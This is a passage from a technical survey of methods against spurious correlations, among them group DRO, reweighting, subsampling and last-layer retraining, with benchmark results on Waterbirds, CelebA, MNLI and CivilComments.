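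Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if the loss is convex in the parameters, non-negative and at most $B_\ell$, its gradient has a norm of at most $B_\nabla$, and the parameters stay in a convex set where their norm is at most $B_\Theta$. With $m$ groups and $T$ steps, we take the average of the parameters over all the steps. Its worst-case risk then exceeds the lowest possible one, in expectation, by at most

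$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \ln m)}{T}}$$

Halving this bound takes four times as many steps, and keeping it constant while doubling the number of groups takes slightly more than four times as many. The guarantee can cover linear classifiers but not neural networks, whose loss is not convex. If the examples come from a fixed training set, the guarantee also applies only to the training risk. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of epochs.

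### Why large networks also need regularisation

Group DRO can trade one group's loss against another's only if the classifier cannot make both small. A large network can usually fit every training example, which brings the training loss close to zero in all groups and so minimises the average and worst-case risk at the same time.

To test whether this happens in practice, Sagawa and colleagues trained large networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI. With standard settings, the networks classified at least 99% of even the worst training group correctly. The researchers then tried two kinds of regularisation, which stops a network from fitting the training data perfectly. One was a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ on large parameters, with $\lambda$ raised from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, after one epoch on the images and three on MNLI. Worst-group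 test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MNLI, ERM | MNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, ERM and group DRO performed similarly on CelebA and MNLI, but group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds, even though both networks had fitted all the training images. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless describe the two methods as similar in this setting.

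On the image datasets, regularisation helped group DRO but made ERM much worse. A regularised network cannot fit every training example, and under ERM the errors fall on the smallest groups because they hardly affect the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst training group was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for group DRO. On MNLI, no penalty strength improved worst-group accuracy, and only early stopping did.

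Small groups are also easier to overfit. In the group DRO network with the strong penalty on Waterbirds, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an adjustment to each group's loss that depends on its size $n_g$:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \left\{ R_g(f) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the adjustment is 0.27 for the smallest group (56 images) and 0.03 for the largest (3,498). Training therefore prioritises the smallest group until its loss is 0.23 below that of the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, $C = 4$ was too large and improved the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

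### Fixed weights and the ERM solution

A simpler approach is to give each group a fixed weight so that all groups count equally. In the two-feature example this has the same solution as group DRO, because the two groups are equally hard. If one group is harder than another, this weighting may leave the harder group with a much higher loss.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weighting leads to the group DRO solution, but finding it means solving the group DRO problem first. For other losses, there may be no such weighting. In their counterexample with two data points, the lowest worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

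They also compared the methods on real data, tuning the penalty and the stopping time for each. Sampling every group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MNLI it gave 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, identify a problem that affects both methods. They study every algorithm that minimises a weighted average of the losses, including those that change the weights during training. They prove that if a linear model has more parameters than training examples, the weights do not affect its final solution.

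A small example with squared error shows why. Suppose the inputs are $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, both with target 1, and the parameters start at zero. Each training step adds a multiple of each input to the parameters. The only combination of the inputs that fits both targets is a third of each, which gives the parameters $(2/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. Giving the second example nine times the weight changes how quickly the model fits each target, but not the final parameters.

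The proof assumes that the training error reaches zero and that the inputs are linearly independent. Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of digits, five zeros and a one. Linear models trained by ERM, reweighting and group DRO converged to the same parameters. A similar theorem holds for squared error and very wide networks, provided the example weights settle at positive values. For linear models with the logistic loss, Zhai and colleagues extend the max-margin result above from fixed example weights to weights that change during training.

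Regularisation changes this only if it keeps the training loss well above zero. Zhai and colleagues prove for wide networks with squared error that if the regularised training risk is below $\epsilon$, the outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Training accuracy can still be high when the loss is kept above zero. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO classified 99.1% of the training images correctly.

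These theorems describe very long training, and a network whose training stops early can behave differently. Group DRO's 17-point lead on Waterbirds under standard training suggests that the theorems do not describe ordinary networks exactly either. But Zhai and colleagues point to benchmarks of real applications where such methods did not significantly improve on ERM, even with early stopping.

Their suggested remedies are to start from a better initial network, collect more data, require larger margins for smaller groups, or replace the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly as the margin grows. With that loss, the final solution of a linear classifier does depend on the example weights.

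### Subsampling to equal group sizes

We can also discard examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, instead of giving a small group more weight. From 1,000 pooled two-feature examples, we would keep the 50 where $x_2$ is wrong and 50 of the 950 where it is right. In these 100 examples, $x_2$ is right half the time, so it is useless as a predictor, while $x_1$ is still right about 80% of the time.

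Discarding examples changes which data the network has to fit, so it can change the final solution even without regularisation. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared discarding examples with reweighting and group DRO. They tried 50 random settings for each method and ran each five times. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic or religious group.

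The accuracy columns show worst-group test accuracy in per cent. The next column shows how many points the average fell when only weak regularisation was allowed, and the last shows median training time per epoch in minutes.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments | Average | Loss without regularisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 9.4 | 39 |
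| Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 12.0 | 33 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 10.3 | 39 |

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MNLI. On the other three data sets, subsampling averages 82.2%, and reweighting and group DRO both average 81.3%. Differences this small are within the variation between runs.

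ERM did far better in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues than in those by Sagawa and colleagues, where its best worst-group accuracy was 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Group DRO's lead over ERM on Waterbirds fell from 27.7 points to 1.6. Both teams used group labels to choose settings, but Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes. Much of group DRO's earlier advantage may therefore have come from poorly tuned ERM.

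The MNLI result is harder to dismiss. Negation words occur in only about 7% of the training pairs, so a classifier has to learn much else to do well. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation, because it discards useful data. But subsampling keeps a similar share of both datasets, 4.4% of MNLI and 4.7% of Waterbirds, and it had the best score on Waterbirds. The results probably differ because comparing sentences takes more examples than telling two kinds of bird apart.

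Subsampling is fast and needs little tuning, so it is a sensible first attempt when the smallest groups contain enough examples to learn the task. Group DRO is worth the extra time if some groups are harder than others or if the spurious feature affects only a small part of the data. Reweighting suits groups of similar difficulty when we need to keep all the examples, but we have to regularise strongly or stop early. All three need group labels or clusters. Idrissi and colleagues found that, without either, giving each class equal weight averaged 76.2%, compared with 74.1% for JTT.

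### How pure the clusters must be

When clusters replace annotated groups, the worst-case objective itself may be lower for the wrong feature. Suppose a clustering algorithm divides the pooled two-feature data, and the highest share of minority examples in any cluster is $r$. Following $x_2$ then has a worst-case error rate of $r$. If the clusters do not depend on $x_1$, following $x_1$ has an error rate of 20% in every cluster. Following $x_1$ therefore has the lower worst-case error only when $r$ exceeds 0.2.

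Cross-entropy gives the same threshold. While $r$ is at most 0.5, the solution is the best classifier for the worst cluster, and its log-odds weight on $x_2$ is $\ln\frac{1-r}{r}$, compared with 1.39 on $x_1$:

| Minority share of the worst cluster | Highest error of following $x_2$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Feature followed in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (random clusters) | 5% | 2.94 | $x_2$ |
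| 10% | 10% | 2.20 | $x_2$ |
| 20% | 20% | 1.39 | neither |
| 30% | 30% | 0.85 | $x_1$ |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | $x_1$ |

With random clusters, minimising the worst-case risk selects the same classifier as ERM, because each cluster has the same make-up as the pooled data. At a minority share of 30%, the classifier predicts the right labels, but its probabilities still depend on $x_2$. If one cluster's minority share is above 50%, the weight on $x_2$ stays at zero as long as another cluster's share is below 50%.

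The clusters can therefore be far from pure, but the worst one has to be small. The minority makes up 5% of the pool, so a cluster containing the whole minority exceeds the threshold only if it holds less than a quarter of the data. A cluster containing half the minority must hold less than an eighth.

A split into equal halves cannot reach the threshold here, because the minority share of either half is at most 10%. ProME, the method by Wang and colleagues, also splits the data in half but avoids this problem because it does not minimise the worst-case risk over the halves.

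Wang and colleagues also give a condition under which their bound on the worst risk over inferred environments extends to the true groups. Each true group must be close to an inferred environment in total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions can assign to the same event. If the distance is $\rho$, the error rate on the true group can exceed the error rate on the inferred environment by up to $\rho$. In our example, the distance between the minority and a cluster with a minority share of 30% is 0.7. An error rate of 20% in the cluster therefore guarantees only an error rate of at most 90% on the minority. For a classifier that follows $x_1$, the actual rate on the minority is 20%. The guarantee is useful only for nearly pure clusters.

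The threshold of 0.2 comes from the stable feature's error rate, so noisier tasks need purer clusters. If the stable feature is always right, as hair colour is in CelebA, the threshold is zero and even random clusters should be enough. Networks trained on CelebA still rely on gender, so the calculation shows which classifier scores best on the objective but doesn't account for everything that affects training.

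An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues gives a better idea of how imprecise the groups can be when training real networks. They used group DRO on CelebA, replacing the gender attribute with lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling and eyeglasses. Together with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO was trained on those four groups and 37.8% with ERM.

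If a cluster contains too few minority examples, we can also reweight the examples inside it. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes group-conditional DRO, a 2021 method that learns weights for individual examples as well as for groups. Tripling the weight of the minority in a cluster where its share is 10% would raise that share to 25%, enough for a classifier that uses $x_1$ to do better on the objective. But the method can also put more weight on examples with wrong labels.

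### The number and size of clusters

Using more clusters can separate the minority better, but each cluster contains fewer examples, so its measured risk is less reliable. If a classifier has a true error rate of 20% everywhere and we divide 320 examples at random into two clusters, the worse one has a measured error rate of about 22% on average. With 20 clusters, the worst has about 40%. Group DRO would then concentrate on a cluster that was worst only by chance.

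The theory in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) supports using a moderate number of fairly large groups. Its guarantee requires enough examples in each group, while the number of groups $K$ adds only a term proportional to $\log K$. Adding clusters therefore weakens the guarantee mainly by making each cluster smaller.

We can merge tiny clusters or, as GEORGE does, discard those that are not well separated. The adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ gives the smallest clusters even higher priority, so it is better suited to small groups that we know are real than to accidental clusters.

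Another remedy limits how far the weights can move from being equal. Cao and Li (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, subtract a penalty from the worst-case objective that grows as the weights become less equal. If the penalty is $\nu$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, the weights become proportional to $\exp(R_g/\nu)$. For groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.4:

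| Penalty strength $\nu$ | Weight of the first group | Weight of the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

With no penalty this is the ordinary worst case, and with a very strong penalty it is equal reweighting. Cao and Li prove that their algorithm finds a solution within a constant factor of the best one, even if some labels are arbitrarily wrong. But they study only a single neuron with squared error, so we cannot use the result to choose $\nu$ for a deep network.

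### Mislabelled examples in the worst group

Wrong labels can make up much of a small group even when they are rare overall. Waterbirds has 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land. If annotators mislabel 1% of all birds and we form the groups from the recorded labels, about 35 landbirds enter the group of waterbirds on land, where only about 55 real waterbirds remain. Nearly 40% of the smallest group is then mislabelled. If annotators mislabel 30% of all birds, the share rises to 96%. Group DRO gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss, and this group's loss stays high because so many of its labels are wrong.

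Methods for noisy labels often do the opposite of DRO. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reduces the weight of examples with a large loss because they are more likely to have wrong labels. That would be a poor choice for spurious correlations, since minority examples also have a large loss, and we cannot distinguish them from mislabelled examples by a single loss value.

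How an example's loss changes during training might be more informative. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses in each batch. It argues that minority examples are selected more often than mislabelled ones, because their losses are consistently high while those of mislabelled examples are erratic. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 10% or 20% wrong labels, the method did better than a version that chose the examples at random. The evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the noise was spread evenly over the classes rather than concentrated in one small group.

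A small, carefully checked data set with group labels seems a safer remedy. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses one to estimate how every other training example affects performance on the groups, and weights that example accordingly. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels outside the checked set were wrong. The paper therefore recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of that set.

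### Groups with different amounts of noise

Some groups are harder than others even when every label is correct. One hospital may have blurrier X-rays, for instance, so that no classifier can do well on them. The worst-case objective can then give up a lot of accuracy elsewhere for a tiny improvement in that group:

| | Error in the noisy group | Error in the clear group | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
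| Classifier A | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Classifier B | 39% | 30% | 39% |
| Lowest possible | 38% | 5% | – |

The objective selects B, although A is much better in the clear group and only one point worse in the noisy one. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) describes the same problem in medical and social studies with several sites. With squared error, a site's risk includes the variance of its outcomes, so a few noisy sites can determine the solution.

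The paper instead proposes minimising the highest regret across groups. A group's regret is its risk minus the lowest possible risk for that group. In the table, A's regrets are 2 and 5 points and B's are 1 and 25, so this criterion selects A. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss a similar variant, which subtracts a baseline from each group's risk.

However, we have to estimate the lowest possible risk, which is difficult for a small group. A large network can reach zero training loss on any group, and using that loss as the estimate would make the regret equal to the ordinary risk, so the estimate should come from held-out data.

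Regret also does not protect against mislabelled clusters. If 80% of the labels in a cluster are wrong, a classifier that reproduces these errors can have an error rate of 20% on those labels. A correct classifier has an error rate of 80%, so its regret is 60 percentage points, and the objective still penalises it.

### The cost in average accuracy

Ignoring $x_2$ lowers accuracy on the pooled two-feature data by 15 points, whatever the training method. If the stable feature determines the label, ignoring $x_2$ need not lower accuracy, and any loss comes from regularisation or from the extra weight on small groups. In the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO's average accuracy was lower than ERM's by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MNLI.

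These averages use the group proportions of the training data, so they favour a classifier that relies on the spurious feature. If minority groups become more common later, training for the worst group can raise average accuracy instead of lowering it. In the two-feature example, following $x_1$ is more accurate than following $x_2$ once the minority exceeds 20% of the data. If we are confident that the minority will stay well below 20%, a penalty on unequal weights, or plain ERM, may be the better choice.

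Part of the drop in average accuracy may also be specific to group DRO. *SAGE* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% and an average of 92.0% for group DRO on Waterbirds. Retraining only the last layer of a network on balanced data scored higher on both, with 92.9% and 93.3%.

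## Applying the methods to pretrained models

People now usually build a classifier from a pretrained model, a network already trained on a large general collection of images or text, instead of starting from random parameters. They fine-tune the model by continuing its training on the new task. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that all the methods they compare on Waterbirds and CelebA, including group DRO and JTT, start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

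A pretrained network may compute the stable feature before we train it on the task. If so, we may only need to change how much its last layer relies on each feature, which takes far less data and computation than training the whole network to minimise the worst group's risk.

### What the representation contains after ERM

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned networks by ERM on three versions of Waterbirds, which differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

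| Matching backgrounds in training | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network that never saw a mismatched background recognised the birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. It did badly on ordinary images because the background outweighed the bird. The network's output for an image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, much as the log-odds add in the two-feature example.

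Only part of the drop on ordinary images comes from a learned correlation. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds could not have learned a link between background and label, yet it scored just 75.2% on ordinary images.

### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turn this observation into a method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

1. Fine-tune the whole network by ERM, without group labels.
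2. Remove the last layer and record the remaining network's output for a held-out set that has group labels.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these outputs, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws and average the weights.

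Suppose the representation contains $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately. ERM on the pooled data gives them log-odds weights of 1.39 and 2.94. Refitting the last layer on a balanced set, where $x_2$ is right half the time, changes the weight of $x_2$ to $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$ and leaves the weight of $x_1$ at 1.39. This raises accuracy in the test environment from 10% to 80%. The last layer's weights depend on the data we fit it on, which is also why reusing a stable classifier's representation on biased target data failed.

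The original worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

DFR is about as good as group DRO on three of the four data sets and three points worse on MNLI, although it needs group labels only for the validation set. On Waterbirds, each balanced draw has 532 images for 2,048 features, so the penalty matters. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%.

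The choice of examples for the refit also matters. When Kirichenko and colleagues refit the classifier on a balanced subset of the training data, CelebA accuracy was only 80.7%. They then left the minority group out of ERM and used it only for the refit, which raised accuracy to 89.0%. The network had probably memorised the minority examples in the first case, so their features no longer resembled those of new examples. If minority examples are scarce, it may be best to keep them out of ERM.

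### The balance of the held-out set

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that refitting the last layer helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training data, and called this a "free lunch". Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for the reason and largely withdrew the claim.

They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority, separately in the data for ERM and the data for refitting, and also trained the ERM comparison model on the held-out data. Refitting gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the training data. It did no better than ERM when the two were equally unbalanced, and it made performance worse when its data were less balanced.

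The earlier gain on Waterbirds came from using a held-out set drawn from the validation data, which is more balanced than the training data. On CelebA and CivilComments, a poor class-balancing method had weakened the ERM models used for comparison. Refitting an ERM model's last layer on class-balanced data still helped when class balancing had damaged the model, restoring worst-group accuracy to about the best that any class-balanced ERM model reached.

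Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), another 2023 method, seems to work without group labels because it balances the groups indirectly. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM model gives to the right label of held-out example $i$, then within each class AFR weights the example in proportion to

$$\exp(-\gamma\, \hat p_i)$$

On the pooled two-feature data, the ERM classifier gives the right label a probability of 98.7% when both features are right, 82.6% when only $x_2$ is, 17.4% when only $x_1$ is and 1.3% when neither is. At $\gamma = 3.6$, the examples where $x_2$ is wrong have about half the total weight, up from 5%, so the refitted layer relies on $x_1$. But the weighting also favours examples where $x_1$ is wrong, so $x_1$ is right in 69% of the weighted data, down from 80%.

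### Editing features instead of choosing examples

HSFM, the 2026 method by Yazdan Parast and colleagues, also freezes everything except the last layer. Instead of selecting balanced examples, it changes the recorded features of a small set of training examples until a last layer fitted to them does well on difficult validation examples:

1. Record the features of a class-balanced sample of training examples, the support set.
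2. In each class, find the validation examples with the highest loss under the current last layer.
3. Take a few training steps on the support set and measure the resulting loss on those difficult examples.
4. Change the support features in the direction that lowers this loss. After several such changes, update the last layer on the new features and return to step 2.

If the support set contained only examples where $x_2$ equals the label, the method could change the recorded value of $x_2$ in some of them until the last layer stopped relying on it. Worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

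| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6 | 30.6 | 64.1 | 78.6 |
| DFR | 92.3 | 88.3 | 72.8 | 90.0 |
| HSFM | 93.1 | 89.2 | 77.2 | 90.4 |

MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs in different places, and Dominoes pairs images of cars and trucks with digits. HSFM improves on DFR by less than one point except on MetaShift, where the validation set has only 81 images and DFR has very little data to fit. HSFM takes a few minutes on a single processor and uses group labels only to choose its settings.

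Blond men make up about 6% of blond people in both the training and validation sets of CelebA, so a balanced validation set cannot explain the result. The search for difficult examples must have done some of the balancing.

This search could go wrong when the stable feature is noisy. In a two-feature validation set where $x_2$ is wrong half the time, the highest losses belong to the 10% of examples where both features are wrong. If the difficult set contained only these examples, lowering its loss would push down the last layer's weight on $x_1$ as well as on $x_2$. If the difficult set were half the validation set, $x_1$ would be right in 80% of it. Mislabelled images, which Hill and colleagues mention are present in Waterbirds, would cause similar trouble.

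### When the representation falls short

Refitting cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues found such a case in Dominoes images like those Shah and colleagues used, which pair a digit with a vehicle. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a logistic regression on the network's features could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without the digit. When the digit always matched, the regression's accuracy was close to the 61.4% obtained from a network trained on digits alone, compared with 50% for guessing.

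Refitting the last layer can help even when the spurious correlation in training is perfect. On a version of Colored MNIST where colour always matched the label in training, it raised worst-group accuracy from 0% with ERM to 77.3%. The network was small and had no pretraining. Refitting probably worked here because a digit's shape is much easier to learn than the difference between a car and a truck.

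Pretraining can give a model features that it couldn't learn from the task's limited data alone. The next table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent. "ERM" means the whole classifier, and "refit" means DFR on the same representation.

| Training of the representation | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, refit | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
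| The task only | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |

Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, so a network trained on it from scratch hardly learns to recognise birds. CelebA is large enough for a network to learn hair colour without ImageNet pretraining. ImageNet features alone do well on Waterbirds, presumably because ImageNet contains many kinds of birds, but less well on hair colour.

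These figures are also relevant to Bao and colleagues' suggestion that models trained from scratch are more prone to spurious correlations. They did not test this, and the digit task that prompted the suggestion also differed from their other tasks in having noisy labels.

In the table, ERM is worse without pretraining, by 68 points on Waterbirds and 7 on CelebA. The large gap on Waterbirds is weak support for the suggestion, because even a balanced refit reached only 53.9% there. The network mostly lacked the stable feature, rather than having it and preferring the background. The effect is small on CelebA, which is the fairer test.

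A representation can also contain the stable feature but mix it with the spurious one. Suppose the stable feature $x_1$ and the spurious feature $x_2$ each take the values $-1$ and $1$, and the representation is a single number, $1.39\,x_1 + 2.94\,x_2$. Fitting a new last layer to balanced data only rescales this number. Its sign still matches that of $x_2$ whenever the features conflict, so accuracy on the minority remains 0%.

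Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, report signs of such mixing in photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had a coloured patch beside them. Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group for the refit and the test. Accuracies in per cent were:

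| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The reported 21-point gain in worst-group accuracy is for the group where ERM did worst. After the refit, a different group, benign lesions without a patch, has the lowest accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is usually defined as each model's lowest accuracy on any group, and by that definition it rose by 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

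Some of this change may come from balancing the classes rather than from the patches. Malignant lesions make up 12% of the training data but half of the balanced set, so the new layer should predict "malignant" more often. That fits the results, since both malignant groups improved and both benign groups got worse. The 98.6% for malignant lesions with a patch may also be too high, because the new layer could have learned to recognise a pasted patch.

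Heat maps of individual neurons showed that some responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images that had one. DFR kept some of these neurons. The evidence is limited to selected examples, and Le and colleagues caution that the heat maps may be inaccurate.

### Scale in vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from images and text together. CLIP, a widely used one, learns to match images with captions, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird", without further training.

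The broadest evidence on scale comes from *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), which covers 194 public models from 16 families. Model size correlated with overall performance (0.68) but not significantly with bias on images that contain several spurious attributes (0.05). When only size changed, larger models gained 2.6% in ImageNet accuracy on average but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a data set of cars in which both the background and a nearby object are spurious.

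*From What to How* (2025) reports a more favourable result for scale. Scores from larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at separating real images of a class from distractors, which are images that show something spuriously linked to the class. The larger versions were also better at telling the class from unrelated ones, so the gain may reflect better recognition in general rather than less reliance on spurious features.

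The two results can both be true, because a larger model may rank real images above distractors more often and still misclassify more cars in the hardest combination of background and object. Worst-group accuracy measures the risk of failure in a minority group more directly, so I would not count on scale alone to solve the problem.

Some tests of these models are harder to interpret. CounterAnimals divides animal photographs into easy and hard sets based on CLIP's accuracy, and people have treated the gap between the sets as a measure of reliance on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that accuracy can fall for other reasons, and that a high score does not show that the model used the animal. Its own test set, COVAR, contains controlled variants of images, so it is closer to a test that changes only one feature.

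Models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 spurious patterns from real-world questions and finds that 15 such models, including the best ones, frequently rely on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns that were not in the fine-tuning data, but lowered overall performance.

A strong pretrained representation does not make the final classifier robust. Yazdan Parast and colleagues trained a last layer by ERM on top of a large frozen CLIP network. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.4%, and HSFM raised this to 80.5%. A much smaller ImageNet network reached 93.1% with HSFM, but it had been fine-tuned on Waterbirds and the CLIP network had not, so the two networks can't be compared directly.

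### Fine-tuned language models

The text results by group come from BERT, a 2018 language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, so they may not carry over to current large language models. ERM's low scores on MNLI and CivilComments in the first comparison with DFR show that pretraining did not remove the reliance on negation words or mentions of demographic groups.

Hill and colleagues got different results on the two data sets. On CivilComments, refitting only the last layer gave almost the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network with the same group balance. The balance of the data seemed to matter much more than the number of layers trained.

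On MNLI, ERM did better than every version of the refit that kept the original group proportions. Even with direct control over the groups, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite later work that found the best mixture for MNLI still has more majority than minority examples. This agrees with the poor result of subsampling on MNLI, so equal groups are a sensible starting point but not always the best choice.

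### Refit, fine-tune or collect data

Refitting the last layer takes the least compute, so it makes sense to try it first. It needs a few hundred group-labelled examples that the network has not trained on, and some of these should be held out of the refit for testing. A network that has had only general pretraining should be fine-tuned by ERM before the refit, which raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 73.1% to 88.3%.

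If one group still does badly, repeating the refit with half of the balanced examples can show whether more of them would help. A clear drop in accuracy suggests they would. If accuracy hardly changes, the representation probably lacks the stable feature or mixes it with the spurious one, and a larger balanced set will not help much.

In that case, fine-tuning the whole network with group DRO is the better option, provided that every training example has a group label and there are enough minority examples. It also makes sense for tasks like MNLI, where it beat DFR by three points. Tuning the regularisation takes several full training runs. Training every layer on a small balanced set is a poor substitute. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues got 35.6% when they trained all layers this way from scratch and 89.3% when they started from ImageNet weights, compared with 92.9% for DFR.

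New data are necessary when a group is missing or has only a handful of examples, but a small amount can be enough if the representation is good. When Kirichenko and colleagues kept both minority groups of Waterbirds out of the ERM stage, a refit on balanced draws of 224 images still reached 89.9%. Deliberately collecting the missing combinations, such as cows on beaches, is therefore more useful than collecting more of the usual data.

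Images can be generated when collecting them is too expensive. *SAGE* clusters the training images within each class and fine-tunes an image generator on the clusters. It adds generated images mainly for rare clusters, then refits the last layer on a generated set with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters. Without group labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. This is lower than DFR on the first two datasets and higher on MetaShift, where DFR had few validation images. But a rare cluster may reflect a pose or the lighting rather than a spurious feature. The method also has no cluster for a combination that never occurs in a class's training images, so someone has to photograph that combination or at least describe it to a generator.

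## Selecting a model and measuring whether it is stable

Training produces many candidate classifiers, because people try several settings and can stop each run at any point. They then choose one by its score on validation data, and a bad choice can undo the benefit of a careful training method. Suppose the candidates in the two-feature example are "answer $x_1$" and "answer $x_2$". On validation data from $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first scores 80% and the second 95%, so we would choose $x_2$. We would choose $x_1$ if the validation data came from the test environment, where $x_1$ still scores 80% but $x_2$ scores only 10%.

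### The source of the validation data

Bao and colleagues ran their comparison twice, first with validation data from the test environment and then with validation data from the training environments. Test accuracies in per cent, with the three beer review tasks averaged, were:

| Method | Colored MNIST, test validation | Colored MNIST, training validation | Reviews, test validation | Reviews, training validation |
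|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 26.15 | 14.25 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Group DRO | 32.51 | 21.06 | 56.4 | 54.2 |
| IRM | 45.41 | 13.13 | 64.2 | 53.6 |
| RGM | 42.49 | 15.33 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| PI | 69.44 | 69.68 | 76.4 | 66.5 |
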